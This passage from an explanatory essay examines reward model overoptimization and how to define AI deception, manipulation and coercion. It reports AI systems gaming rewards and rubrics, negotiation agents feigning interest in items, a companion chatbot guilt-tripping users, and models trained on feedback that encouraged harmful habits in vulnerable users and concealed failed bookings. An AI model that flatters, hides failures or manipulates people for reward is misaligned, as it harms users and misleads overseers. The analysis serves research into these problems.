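| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training improves the answers because it mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first. If training is strong, the answers get much worse while the score keeps rising.

Errors in a measure do harm when they favor particular kinds of answer, because optimization selects for those answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score inflated by the same amount for every answer still ranks them correctly, so selecting for it does no harm.

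### The summarizer and the negotiators

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed the same pattern in a real system. At OpenAI, they used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts.

To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, the researchers trained a series of models against an early version of it, with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting. Labelers then compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more, the labelers' ratings fell well below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, higher scores from the reward model went with worse ratings from the labelers.

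The most heavily optimized summaries were long and strange. A post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics became "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by a string of complaints and a plea for help. Summaries of very different posts used almost the same phrases. They still gave the rough gist, which may be part of why they scored well.

The method worked when the researchers stopped optimizing in time. People preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 65 percent of the time, even after a correction for length. Labelers could also detect the failure easily because the text was visibly bad. They had a short post to check each summary against, whereas someone judging career advice has no comparable text.

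In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents at Facebook to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each side had its own secret values for the items and earned points for what it received. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people and then practiced against another agent to earn more points.

When the researchers let both agents keep learning, the agents' messages diverged from human language. The reward depended only on points, not on whether the English was readable. Kenton and colleagues call the resulting language incomprehensible to humans, which is stronger than the original paper's wording. Lewis and colleagues dealt with the problem by freezing one agent and regularly retraining the other on human dialogues.

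The final agents in "Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues" wrote mostly fluent English, but they had learned to bargain with a simulated partner, a frozen agent trained only to imitate people. The strongest version beat that partner by an average of 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people, it won by only 4.6 to 4.2, and 57 percent of the negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 77 percent for the agent that only imitated people. It tended to repeat the same demand, and people often walked away with nothing rather than give in. Some agents also pretended to want a worthless item so that they could later "concede" it, although nobody had designed them to do this.

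### Checklists as rewards

A single score for "overall quality" doesn't show which qualities it rewards. Developers have therefore begun to use rubrics, which are checklists of things a good answer should contain. A second model checks the answer against each item, and software adds up the points. Designers can read a rubric and correct it, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this method on medical questions. After training, a small open model called Qwen3-4B covered more of the rubric items, raising its score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

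The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. These results are partly explained by the reward. When the researchers edited answers from the untrained model, mentioning an extra relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A rubric for the job question could fail in the same way, by giving points to an answer that mentions savings, references and health insurance but never says whether to leave.

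Length alone did not explain the decline, since cutting the answers by 42 percent left the score on the physicians' criteria unchanged. Another test grouped the rubric items and gave an answer credit only if it satisfied everything in a group and avoided a specified failure. This raised the score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so the study doesn't show how doctors would have rated the answers. The problem also varied with the subject, and in creative and other writing tasks, judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model almost every time.

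*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) examined whether a better judge would solve the problem. With a weak judge, much of the credit the trained model gained was for rubric items that three stronger models agreed were missing from its answers. A strong judge made far fewer such mistakes. But even after training with the strong judge, the three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, and the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they judged without it.

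About 90 percent of the points in these rubrics were for including something, and few were for avoiding errors or irrelevant material. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because people can list what an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it might mislead. They found a correlation between items that reward inclusion and longer answers, but did not test whether rebalancing the rubric would fix the problem. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in chat, science and medicine, where the total score rose while the scores for some aspects of quality fell.

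Developers can also collect new human ratings during training and update the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Recommender systems and advertising

One could argue that conversational AI raises no new alignment problem. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts that people see, had many of the same problems long before chatbots. Their designers also optimize a substitute for what users need, and their recommendations also affect what users later want. Advertisers have measured and influenced people's choices for even longer.

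The objection is largely right about the kind of problem. Gabriel and colleagues treat clicks as a form of revealed preference with the same weaknesses, since a person may click a link without benefiting from it or endorsing the choice. Stiennon and colleagues cite YouTube recommendations that promoted clickbait as an example of what happens when a system optimizes a simple measure.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning. Its developers found that a reward model could be exploited, and argued that direct feedback from users reduced this risk. Training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for training on the reward model. Direct feedback removes errors in predicting what users will do, but it doesn't show whether watching more is good for them.

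Good conversation is in some respects harder to specify than good recommendation. A recommender chooses among existing items, which its designers can inspect or remove. An assistant writes a new reply for each user, so nobody can review its possible replies in advance. It can also respond to users' doubts, and users often tell it about the decision they are trying to make. People usually know that an advertisement is meant to sell them something, but they may turn to an assistant for impartial advice. These differences give an assistant more opportunities to influence users, but experiments are needed to determine how much it does.

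Feedback is also harder to interpret in a conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot, describes attempts to predict which replies would get a thumbs-up or lead the user to continue. The predictions agreed well with the main reward model but proved unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the signal favored flattery. They also tended to click it after a concrete answer but not after a clarifying question, which favored long answers over questions. Yet the best first reply to someone wondering whether to leave a job may well be a question about their savings or their health.

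## Deception, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

A reply that flatters a user into clicking thumbs-up could count as deception, manipulation or mere politeness, depending on the definition. The definition matters in practice because developers need a way to recognize manipulation before they can test for it, as do lawmakers who want to restrict it. The European Union has its own legal definition of manipulation.

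Roughly speaking, deceiving people means giving them a false belief. Persuading them means changing their minds by offering reasons they can inspect and reject, and coercing them means leaving them no acceptable alternative. Manipulating them means influencing them in a way that bypasses or subverts their reasoning, though philosophers disagree about what exactly that involves.

### Four test cases

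Four imaginary cases help to show where the definitions differ:

- **Flattery.** A user asks for an opinion on a business plan that has a serious flaw. The assistant calls the plan excellent, and the user gives the reply a top rating. The developers train the assistant on such ratings.
- **One-sided facts.** Before a local vote, a user asks whether a new rail line is a good idea. The assistant lists thirty true facts in its favor and leaves out the two strongest objections. The user concludes that there are no serious objections and votes yes. The developers trained this assistant to change people's opinions.
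- **A slight lean.** Ten million users ask whether they should leave their jobs. The assistant gives each of them accurate reasons on both sides and says openly that it leans slightly toward staying. Its ratings do not depend on which way it leans.
- **A plea at goodbye.** A user says good night to a companion chatbot. It replies that it will be lonely and begs the user not to go, and the user stays for another 20 minutes. The developers trained it to prolong conversations.

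### Deception without intention

Kenton and colleagues adapt their definition of deception from work on animal signals by the biologists Searcy and Nowicki. In their version, an AI system deceives a person if:

1. the person registers something, Y, from the system, where Y can be the absence of a message;
2. the person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
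3. X is not true.

These conditions don't require the signaler to intend anything, so they can apply to very simple creatures. A hoverfly has no sting, but it has the yellow and black stripes of a wasp. A bird that leaves it alone does what would be sensible if the stripes meant a sting, and the fly benefits, presumably without planning to.

The flattery case also meets the conditions. The user reads praise (Y), takes it to mean that the plan is good (X), and gives the rating a good plan would deserve. The rating benefits the system, but the plan is not good. The bargaining agents that pretended to want a worthless item met the conditions too, whenever the other side gave something up in return.

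Searcy and Nowicki did not count withholding a signal as deception. Biologists had mostly applied that idea to cooperative situations, while most studies of animal signals concern fights or mate choice, where nobody expects cooperation. Kenton and colleagues included withholding in their definition because people want AI systems to cooperate with them.

This addition settles the case of the one-sided facts. Every sentence in the assistant's reply is true, but the reply mentions no objections, so the user concludes that there are none. The verdict would change if the user had asked for the best arguments in favor of the rail line, because leaving out objections would then not suggest that none exist.

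Deception differs from error in that the response must benefit the system. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring benefit by the training objective, for example by a higher reward. The same false praise would be a mistake if the developers had not trained the system on ratings or anything else that the praise improved. The distinction is useful because designers cannot remove every cause of error, since some errors happen by chance, but they can change what a system gains from a false statement. They can also assess benefit more easily than biologists, who have to infer it from evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure.

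### Deception with intention

Most definitions of deception are stricter. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds broad agreement that a deceiver intends to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. It also points out that a deceiver can do this without saying anything false. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes that really happened.

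Intention and belief sound like things that only a mind could have, but researchers can define them by behavior. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, do so, building on earlier work by Ward and others. In their definition, a signaler S deceives a target T about a statement if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the statement, and it is false; and
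3. S does not believe the statement.

An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. An agent intends to bring about a result if it would be willing to act differently were that result guaranteed to happen anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. The signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaler knows which. The signaler either defends its position or retreats. The target sees this move and decides whether to attack. It gains 1 point for attacking a weak signaler or leaving a strong one alone. The signaler gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

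Suppose the target attacks only signalers that retreat. A weak signaler gets 1 point if it retreats, because the target attacks, and 2 points if it defends, so it always defends. The target then can't tell weak signalers from strong ones, and it does best to leave them all alone, since nine out of ten are strong.

In this game, a weak signaler deceives the target by defending. The target acts as though it had seen that the signaler was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen weakness, so it falsely believes that the signaler is strong. The signaler also intends to prevent the attack. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaler would retreat and collect 3 points instead of 2, so it defends only to prevent an attack.

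Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of training the signaler not to deceive. One removed the signaler's influence on the target from the model used in training. The signaler became honest in the war game, but it learned nothing in a second game in which it could score only by giving the target information. The other method checked each new strategy against the definition of deception and rejected deceptive ones. With this method, the signaler became honest in both games and still learned to communicate in the second.

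The comparison shows why a precise definition is useful, since training that removes all influence on people would also prevent a system from teaching or advising them. However, the successful method checked every possible situation in two tiny games, which would be impossible for a chatbot that can receive almost any message.

The two definitions can classify the same flattery differently. To apply the definition that requires intention, we would have to find out whether the assistant would still praise the plan if it were sure of a top rating, and whether it recognizes the flaw. We could test the latter by showing it the same plan and saying that a stranger wrote it. If it still missed the flaw, its praise would be wrong but not deceptive under this definition. Kenton and colleagues would call the praise deceptive whether or not the assistant recognized the flaw, as long as the false praise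 earned a better rating.

### Persuasion and coercion

Some writers use "persuasion" for any influence on what people think. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for influence that a person can at least in theory resist, which includes manipulation. The paper defines rational persuasion more narrowly. An AI system's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behavior, beliefs or preferences by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

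Rational persuasion can involve emotion, since feelings often carry information relevant to a decision. It also has to suit the listener. El-Sayed and colleagues say sound arguments in technical language the listener can't follow are closer to manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may give a client good evidence about the health benefits of exercise and also make the client ashamed of their body. An assistant can do both in a single reply.

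Carroll and colleagues, following the philosopher Allen Wood, define coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one. A robber with a gun does not interfere with the victim's reasoning, and the victim sensibly hands over the wallet. Coercion is therefore usually open, and it relies on the victim thinking clearly enough to see that only one choice is acceptable.

In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues considered coercion by AI largely hypothetical. A chatbot that only sends messages has few ways to remove someone's alternatives, although an agent with access to their files or email would have more. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could also exercise coercive power by hiding some options from people who depend on it to learn what their options are.

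None of the four test cases is coercion. The user who hears the companion's plea can close the app and lose little by doing so. The case would be closer to coercion if the companion threatened to erase years of shared conversations and the user had few other people to talk to.

### Three kinds of manipulation

Kenton and colleagues introduce manipulation with a list of tactics. To get someone to do B instead of A, a system might charm them, make them feel guilty, suggest that their friends would disapprove of A, make them doubt their own judgment, or threaten to stop talking to them. It is hard to say what these tactics have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposed answers into three groups.

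One view is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such advertisements worked. But most tactics that people call manipulative still let the victim reason, so a strict reading excludes them. A looser reading, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, includes too much. For example, someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to make an impression that one day's clothes can't justify, but few people would call that manipulation.

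Another group treats manipulation as trickery. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should be on what matters for the choice. The paper defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone fall short of these standards. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as centered on the influencer, who must act intentionally.

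The trickery account does not easily cover nagging. A teenager who begs for a new phone every day need not give the parents a false belief or an inappropriate feeling. The parents may give in just to make the begging stop.

The third group of accounts, designed for such cases, treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from medical ethics, a doctor makes clear that they will be displeased if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to keep the relationship friendly. Most philosophers who describe manipulation this way think pressure is only one form of it.

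Kenton and colleagues combine all three. On their definition, a language agent's message manipulates a person if the person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the agent, for at least one of these reasons:

- the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state; or
- the person was under pressure, facing a cost from the agent for not doing as it said.

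The flattery and the one-sided facts count as manipulation under this definition because they produce false beliefs. Most deception does too, since a false belief is a faulty mental state. The companion's plea qualifies because it makes the user feel inappropriate guilt, or because it puts pressure on a user who expects the companion to sulk. Advice that leans slightly one way does not qualify, because the user weighs real reasons and the system gains nothing from the answer.

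Joining the three accounts with "or" covers more cases but does not explain why they all count as manipulation. In a 2025 book, Noggle proposes that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes, with trickery causing a faulty mental state and pressure causing people to act against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen, also in a 2025 book, argues that no set of conditions can define manipulation. He holds that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles clear examples, with no sharp boundary.

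Kenton and colleagues accept a definition that is too broad because they want developers to notice every kind of influence that might be a problem. They acknowledge that such a definition can include harmless entertainment. A joke may depend on a false belief that lasts until the punchline, and a novel plays on its readers' feelings. They suggest that some of these cases might not count if the system makes clear that it is providing entertainment.

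### Hidden and careless influence

A well-known definition focuses on whether the target notices. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. They regard the harm to people's autonomy as deeper than any economic loss. Hidden influence prevents people from weighing someone else's aims when they decide.

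This definition fits the one-sided facts, since the user does not know that the assistant left out objections in order to change the user's vote. It fits flattery for a similar reason. It fits the companion less well, because the companion makes its plea openly. The user knows that the companion is trying to keep the conversation going, but may not know that a company trained it to do so.

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation can be completely open. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice can see exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip.

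Klenk also objects that, because the definition requires influence to be hidden, an attempt that the target notices doesn't count as manipulation. A car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride, for example, would not be manipulating a buyer who notices. Klenk thinks this makes too much depend on the victim and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restricting manipulators.

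A supporter of the definition could reply that any influence people can see is either persuasion or coercion. Carroll and colleagues come close to this position when they argue that someone who is aware of an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But it seems wrong to say that a companion coerces a user who recognizes the plea, resents it and stays anyway.

Klenk instead proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the method shows the person any reasons for it. The father in the example may believe there are good reasons not to go to New York. He still manipulates Janice if he would have used the guilt trip even if it did nothing to reveal those reasons to her.

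On this view, the one-sided facts can be manipulative even if they are all good reasons to support the rail line, because manipulation depends on why the assistant chose them. If it would have used jokes or invented statistics just as readily had they changed more votes, its influence was careless. Training that rewards only the change in opinion gives an assistant no incentive to prefer good reasons over anything else that works.

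### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four features, which they call axes, that a definition of manipulation by AI might include, but they do not propose a single definition. Each feature is difficult to measure or interpret.

**Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. Researchers can look for such incentives with causal diagrams of the training setup. But a system may fail to learn the behavior that training would reward, and it may manipulate people without any incentive, for example by imitating manipulative text from the internet. A system's power to influence people and the length of time over which it optimizes also matter. A video recommender can't make someone addicted with one suggestion, but it might with hundreds.

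One account holds that a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This distinguishes systematic manipulation from accidents, such as a system trying a manipulative message once while exploring and never repeating it. However, there is no agreed way to measure intent, because that usually requires knowing what the system expects to happen.

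**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable test because they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself can make them more likely to say that it influenced them. It is also unclear how much they need to know for the influence not to count as covert. A user might know that a program is selecting the news but not what its developers trained it to achieve.

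One way to judge whether a system has harmed someone is to ask whether they would have been better off without its action, but then someone has to decide what would otherwise have happened. Comparing people with their earlier selves is not enough, because everybody changes, and many changes are good. If a news service makes its readers less politically extreme than they would otherwise have become, whether it has harmed or helped them is a political question.

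Some researchers avoid that question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would rule out useful systems. For example, a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises has to change what students believe, and people can knowingly ask for such influence.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from the way a system influences someone, from outcome harm, which comes from what happens as a result. Manipulation causes process harm because it damages a person's ability to decide, even if the decision turns out well. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but, like manipulation, it can cause outcome harm. For example, a system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might go on to develop an eating disorder.

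El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by how it influences people. Output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone does, believes or prefers by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, in a way likely to damage the person's decision-making. The definition does not mention the system's intentions or require the system to gain anything.

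They give several reasons for focusing on process harm. Outcomes depend heavily on the person. For example, advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Developers can also examine a conversation much more easily than they can trace its effects. Companies already had rules about outcomes such as self-harm, but had paid less attention to the process.

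El-Sayed and colleagues also rank techniques by their risk of process harm:

| Risk | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Higher | Deception; threats, guilt and other manipulative strategies |
| Intermediate | Seeming human; building trust through praise or agreement; altering how a choice appears, for example by selecting facts |
| Lower | Adapting a message to the person |

Personalization is low on the list because it can make honest advice more relevant. Someone who wants to cut their carbon emissions has good reason to hear about the environmental benefits of trains. But it can make other techniques more effective, for example by directing frightening messages at anxious people. El-Sayed and colleagues say the ranking is inexact and use it only to decide which problems to work on first.

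### How the definitions classify the four cases

The verdicts in this table are inferences from the definitions. "If intended" means the definition applies only if the system has the required intention.

| Definition | Flattery | One-sided facts | Slight lean | Plea at goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, no intention required (Kenton and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if the user expects a balanced answer | No | Yes, if the user wrongly believes that it will be lonely |
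| Deception, intention required (Sahbane and colleagues) | If intended | If intended | No | If intended and the user believes it |
| Manipulation by bypassing reason, faulty mental state or pressure (Kenton and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manipulation as an attempt to cause faulty mental states (Noggle, 1996) | If intended | If intended | No | If intended |
| Manipulation as hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | If intended | If intended | No | Probably not, if the user sees the aim |
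| Manipulation as careless influence (Klenk) | Yes, if the system has aims | Yes, if the system has aims | No | Yes, if the system has aims |
| Manipulative output (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Axes present (Carroll and colleagues) | Incentive, covertness, probably harm | Incentive, covertness, possibly harm | Possibly harm | Incentive, possibly harm |
| Coercion | No | No | No | No |
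| Process harm | Yes | Some | No | Yes |
| Outcome harm | Possible | Possible | Possible, and large in total | Possible |

The reply with one-sided facts only partly meets the definition of manipulative output because it contains relevant facts, as rational persuasion does. It is manipulative to the extent that its selection of facts hides what matters most to the decision.

El-Sayed and colleagues assume that AI systems can't have mental states, which would make the companion's claim to be lonely false. If the companion did have feelings of some kind, the claim might be true and therefore not deceptive. It could still be manipulative, because even a person who really is lonely can make someone feel excessively guilty about going to bed.

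No definition of deception, manipulation or coercion applies to the slight lean, because each covers only one influencer and one person at a time. Suppose the lean changes the decision of one user in 200. Each user has heard honest reasons and remains free to ignore them, but among ten million users, 50,000 will stay in jobs they would otherwise have left. If the lean is mistaken, its errors all go in the same direction, whereas those of thousands of human advisers would partly cancel out. This effect can be detected only by adding up outcome harm across all users.

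### Smoking warnings and white lies

Pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packs may frighten smokers into quitting without telling them anything new. Kenton and colleagues accept that such pictures would count as manipulation under their definition because they bypass deliberation. They would rather know when an AI system manipulates people, even if it helps them.

The trickery account can give the opposite verdict, that the pictures are not manipulative. Smoking is dangerous, so fear of it may be appropriate, and in that case the pictures don't give anyone a faulty mental state. Their influence isn't hidden either, because smokers know why they are there. On Klenk's view, the verdict depends on how the health agency chose the pictures. An agency that wanted to make the danger vivid was showing people a reason to quit, but its influence was careless, and therefore manipulative, if it used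 whatever image scored best in trials without caring whether the image showed such a reason.

The disagreement matters for chatbots that give health advice. A developer could reward such a chatbot when users stop smoking, which might train it to frighten them if fear works better than statistics. The smokers who quit would benefit, and the frightening messages might all be true. Whether the developer should prevent this depends on whether good outcomes can justify bypassing someone's reasoning, which a definition of manipulation cannot settle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered, but many think there is always a presumption against it.

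The definitions also differ on white lies. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether their dog suffered before it died. The vet's notes suggest that it did, but the assistant says it didn't, and the user stops blaming themselves. Under a definition that required harm, this lie might not count as deception. Kenton and colleagues deliberately leave out any condition about whether the person benefits, so under their definition a kind lie can be deceptive. They would prefer to know whether an AI system's statements are true, and they think it can usually help people without deceiving them.

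But under the same definition, the lie counts as an error if the system gains nothing from the user's response. That is a strange result if the assistant had read the notes and deliberately contradicted them, and a definition based on intention handles that case better. In practice, an assistant trained on ratings will often gain from a comforting lie, so the lie would usually count as deception under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

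### Systems without clear intentions

Several of the definitions depend on what a system is trying to do, and nobody knows how to determine this reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different website designs and keeps those that make people buy more or stay longer. The resulting website could have features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, although the algorithm has nothing like a person's intentions.

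One response is that manipulation never requires intention. Another is that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone, but this seems to ignore what happens to its users. Some philosophers take a middle position and say that such technology manipulates people in a looser sense or has "manipulation-like" effects. Another option is to blame the designers, who may have manipulated users by taking too little care over how their system would influence people, even if they never wanted it to do so.

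Human manipulators don't always have clear intentions either. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and that seems to be their point, but Joan never consciously intends it. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it. Klenk's similar definition may suit AI systems better than definitions that require a plan to mislead, though it still requires the system to have an aim.

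Carroll and colleagues discuss conditions for intent that Henry Ashton proposed, inspired by criminal law, and that could be tested on a machine. Under these conditions, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. The companion that pleads could easily meet most of them. It could have said good night, it can observe whether the user keeps writing, and longer conversations earned it more reward in training. Foresight is harder to establish, because researchers would have to find out whether the model expected the plea to keep the user there.

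Kenton and colleagues avoid that problem by replacing intention with benefit, but their definition can then classify identical behaviour differently. Suppose two AI companions make the same plea to a user. One learned to plead because doing so prolonged conversations and earned a reward, while the other copied the plea from romantic novels and gained nothing from the user's response. On their definition, only the first manipulates the user. Carroll and colleagues make the related objection that developers need to look at the training data as well as the objective. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition treats the two companions alike, which makes it more useful for checking individual replies.

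The difference between the two companions matters for correcting them. Removing romantic pleas from the training data might be enough for the one that copied them. The other may learn a new way to keep users talking if its developers penalize pleas but continue to reward long conversations. Carroll and colleagues suggest that one sign of planning could be that a system changes its behavior in ways that preserve its influence. If a companion switched tactics as soon as a plea failed, without any further training, that would be some evidence that it was trying to keep the user there.

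## How training on approval can reward influencing the judge

A companion chatbot that earned more reward for long conversations had an incentive to make its user feel guilty, so it learned to plead. An ordinary assistant can have a similar incentive if its developers train it on people's ratings. People rate a reply after reading it, so the assistant can earn a higher rating by changing what they believe or how they feel.

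### The path from reply to reward

In a causal influence diagram, such an incentive appears as a path of arrows. The diagram has points for the system's decision, its reward and whatever matters in between, and arrows that show what directly affects what. For a reply that the user rates, the simplest diagram is

reply → user's state → rating → reward.

The user's state means their beliefs, mood and preferences after reading the reply. A fuller diagram would also have an arrow directly from the reply to the rating, because a user can like one reply better than another even if neither changes their beliefs or mood.

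*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a rule for reading these diagrams. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. If there is such a path, the incentive exists for at least some strengths of the effects along it. The path above runs through the user's state, so the system may have an incentive to change the user.

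A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over a user's state when changing that state is a means to reward. More exactly, suppose the user rates the system's best reply, but in the frame of mind that a different reply would have produced. The incentive exists if this would change the expected reward, whichever optimal strategy the system follows.

Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to a recommender that earns reward for clicks. Its posts can change users' opinions, which affect what they click. The recommender may therefore gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict. It has no incentive to control the opinions users held beforehand, because it can't change them.

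A diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, and someone has to decide what to include in it. Carroll and colleagues point out that it may be unclear where a person's beliefs end and their preferences begin. They also note that a system may not act on an incentive if training uses too little data or stops too early, if the model lacks the capacity, or if it settles on a strategy that no small change would improve.

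Replacing the human judge with a reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. If flattery had led InstructGPT's labelers to give higher ratings, the reward model would have learned to score flattery highly, and training could then have favored it without changing anyone's state of mind.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot can answer each user candidly or with flattery, and its developers train it to get as many thumbs-ups as possible. Most users prefer candor, but a few are susceptible to flattery. This table shows invented probabilities of a thumbs-up.

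| | Ordinary users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Flattering reply | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A chatbot that is always candid has an average approval of 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790. One that always flatters averages 0.98 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.410. One that flatters only the susceptible users averages 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802, the highest of the three.

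The developers would see approval rise from 79.0 to 80.2 percent, which looks like a small improvement. If they read 100 randomly chosen chats, they would find about two with flattery on average, and they would have a 13 percent chance of finding none. They could easily mistake one or two flattering replies for occasional lapses.

The chatbot doesn't have to recognize susceptible users perfectly. With these numbers, flattery raises expected approval whenever the chance that a user is susceptible exceeds 40 percent. Suppose 90 percent of susceptible users and 1 percent of ordinary users mention that they consult the chatbot about every decision. About 65 percent of the users who mention this are susceptible, so flattering everyone who mentions it raises average approval to 0.797. About a third of the people it flatters are ordinary users, most of whom would have preferred a candid reply.

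If 5 percent of ordinary users also mentioned it, only 27 percent of all the users who mentioned it would be susceptible, and the chatbot would do better to answer them candidly. The outcome depends on how much the chatbot can learn about its users, which is one reason personal profiles and long conversations matter.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce such strategies. They call the result feedback gaming, where a system earns good ratings by exploiting weaknesses in how people give them. They distinguish it from feedback tampering, which changes people more deeply, for example by altering their values.

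The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model replied to simulated users, and another language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had given them a thumbs-down. Training made replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely, and the updated model then began the next round.

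They used four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit that the user wanted to indulge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip, table or ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To say that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
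| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Before training, the model's behavior was almost entirely acceptable except in some of the advice cases, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. The researchers also found harmful behavior after training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

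In the booking setting, the software always returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to hide it. Dragan, who also worked on the study, gave similar examples in the 2024 talk. If a restaurant is full, an assistant might replace another customer's reservation with the user's, or persuade the user to eat elsewhere. The user may give a thumbs-up either way, without knowing what the assistant did.

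### Targeting a small minority

It's unlikely that all therapy users would reward a chatbot for supporting their addictions. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded such support, and a group who rewarded good advice. The model received notes about each user, like those an assistant with a memory feature keeps. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

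Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. The same strategy wins in the invented example.

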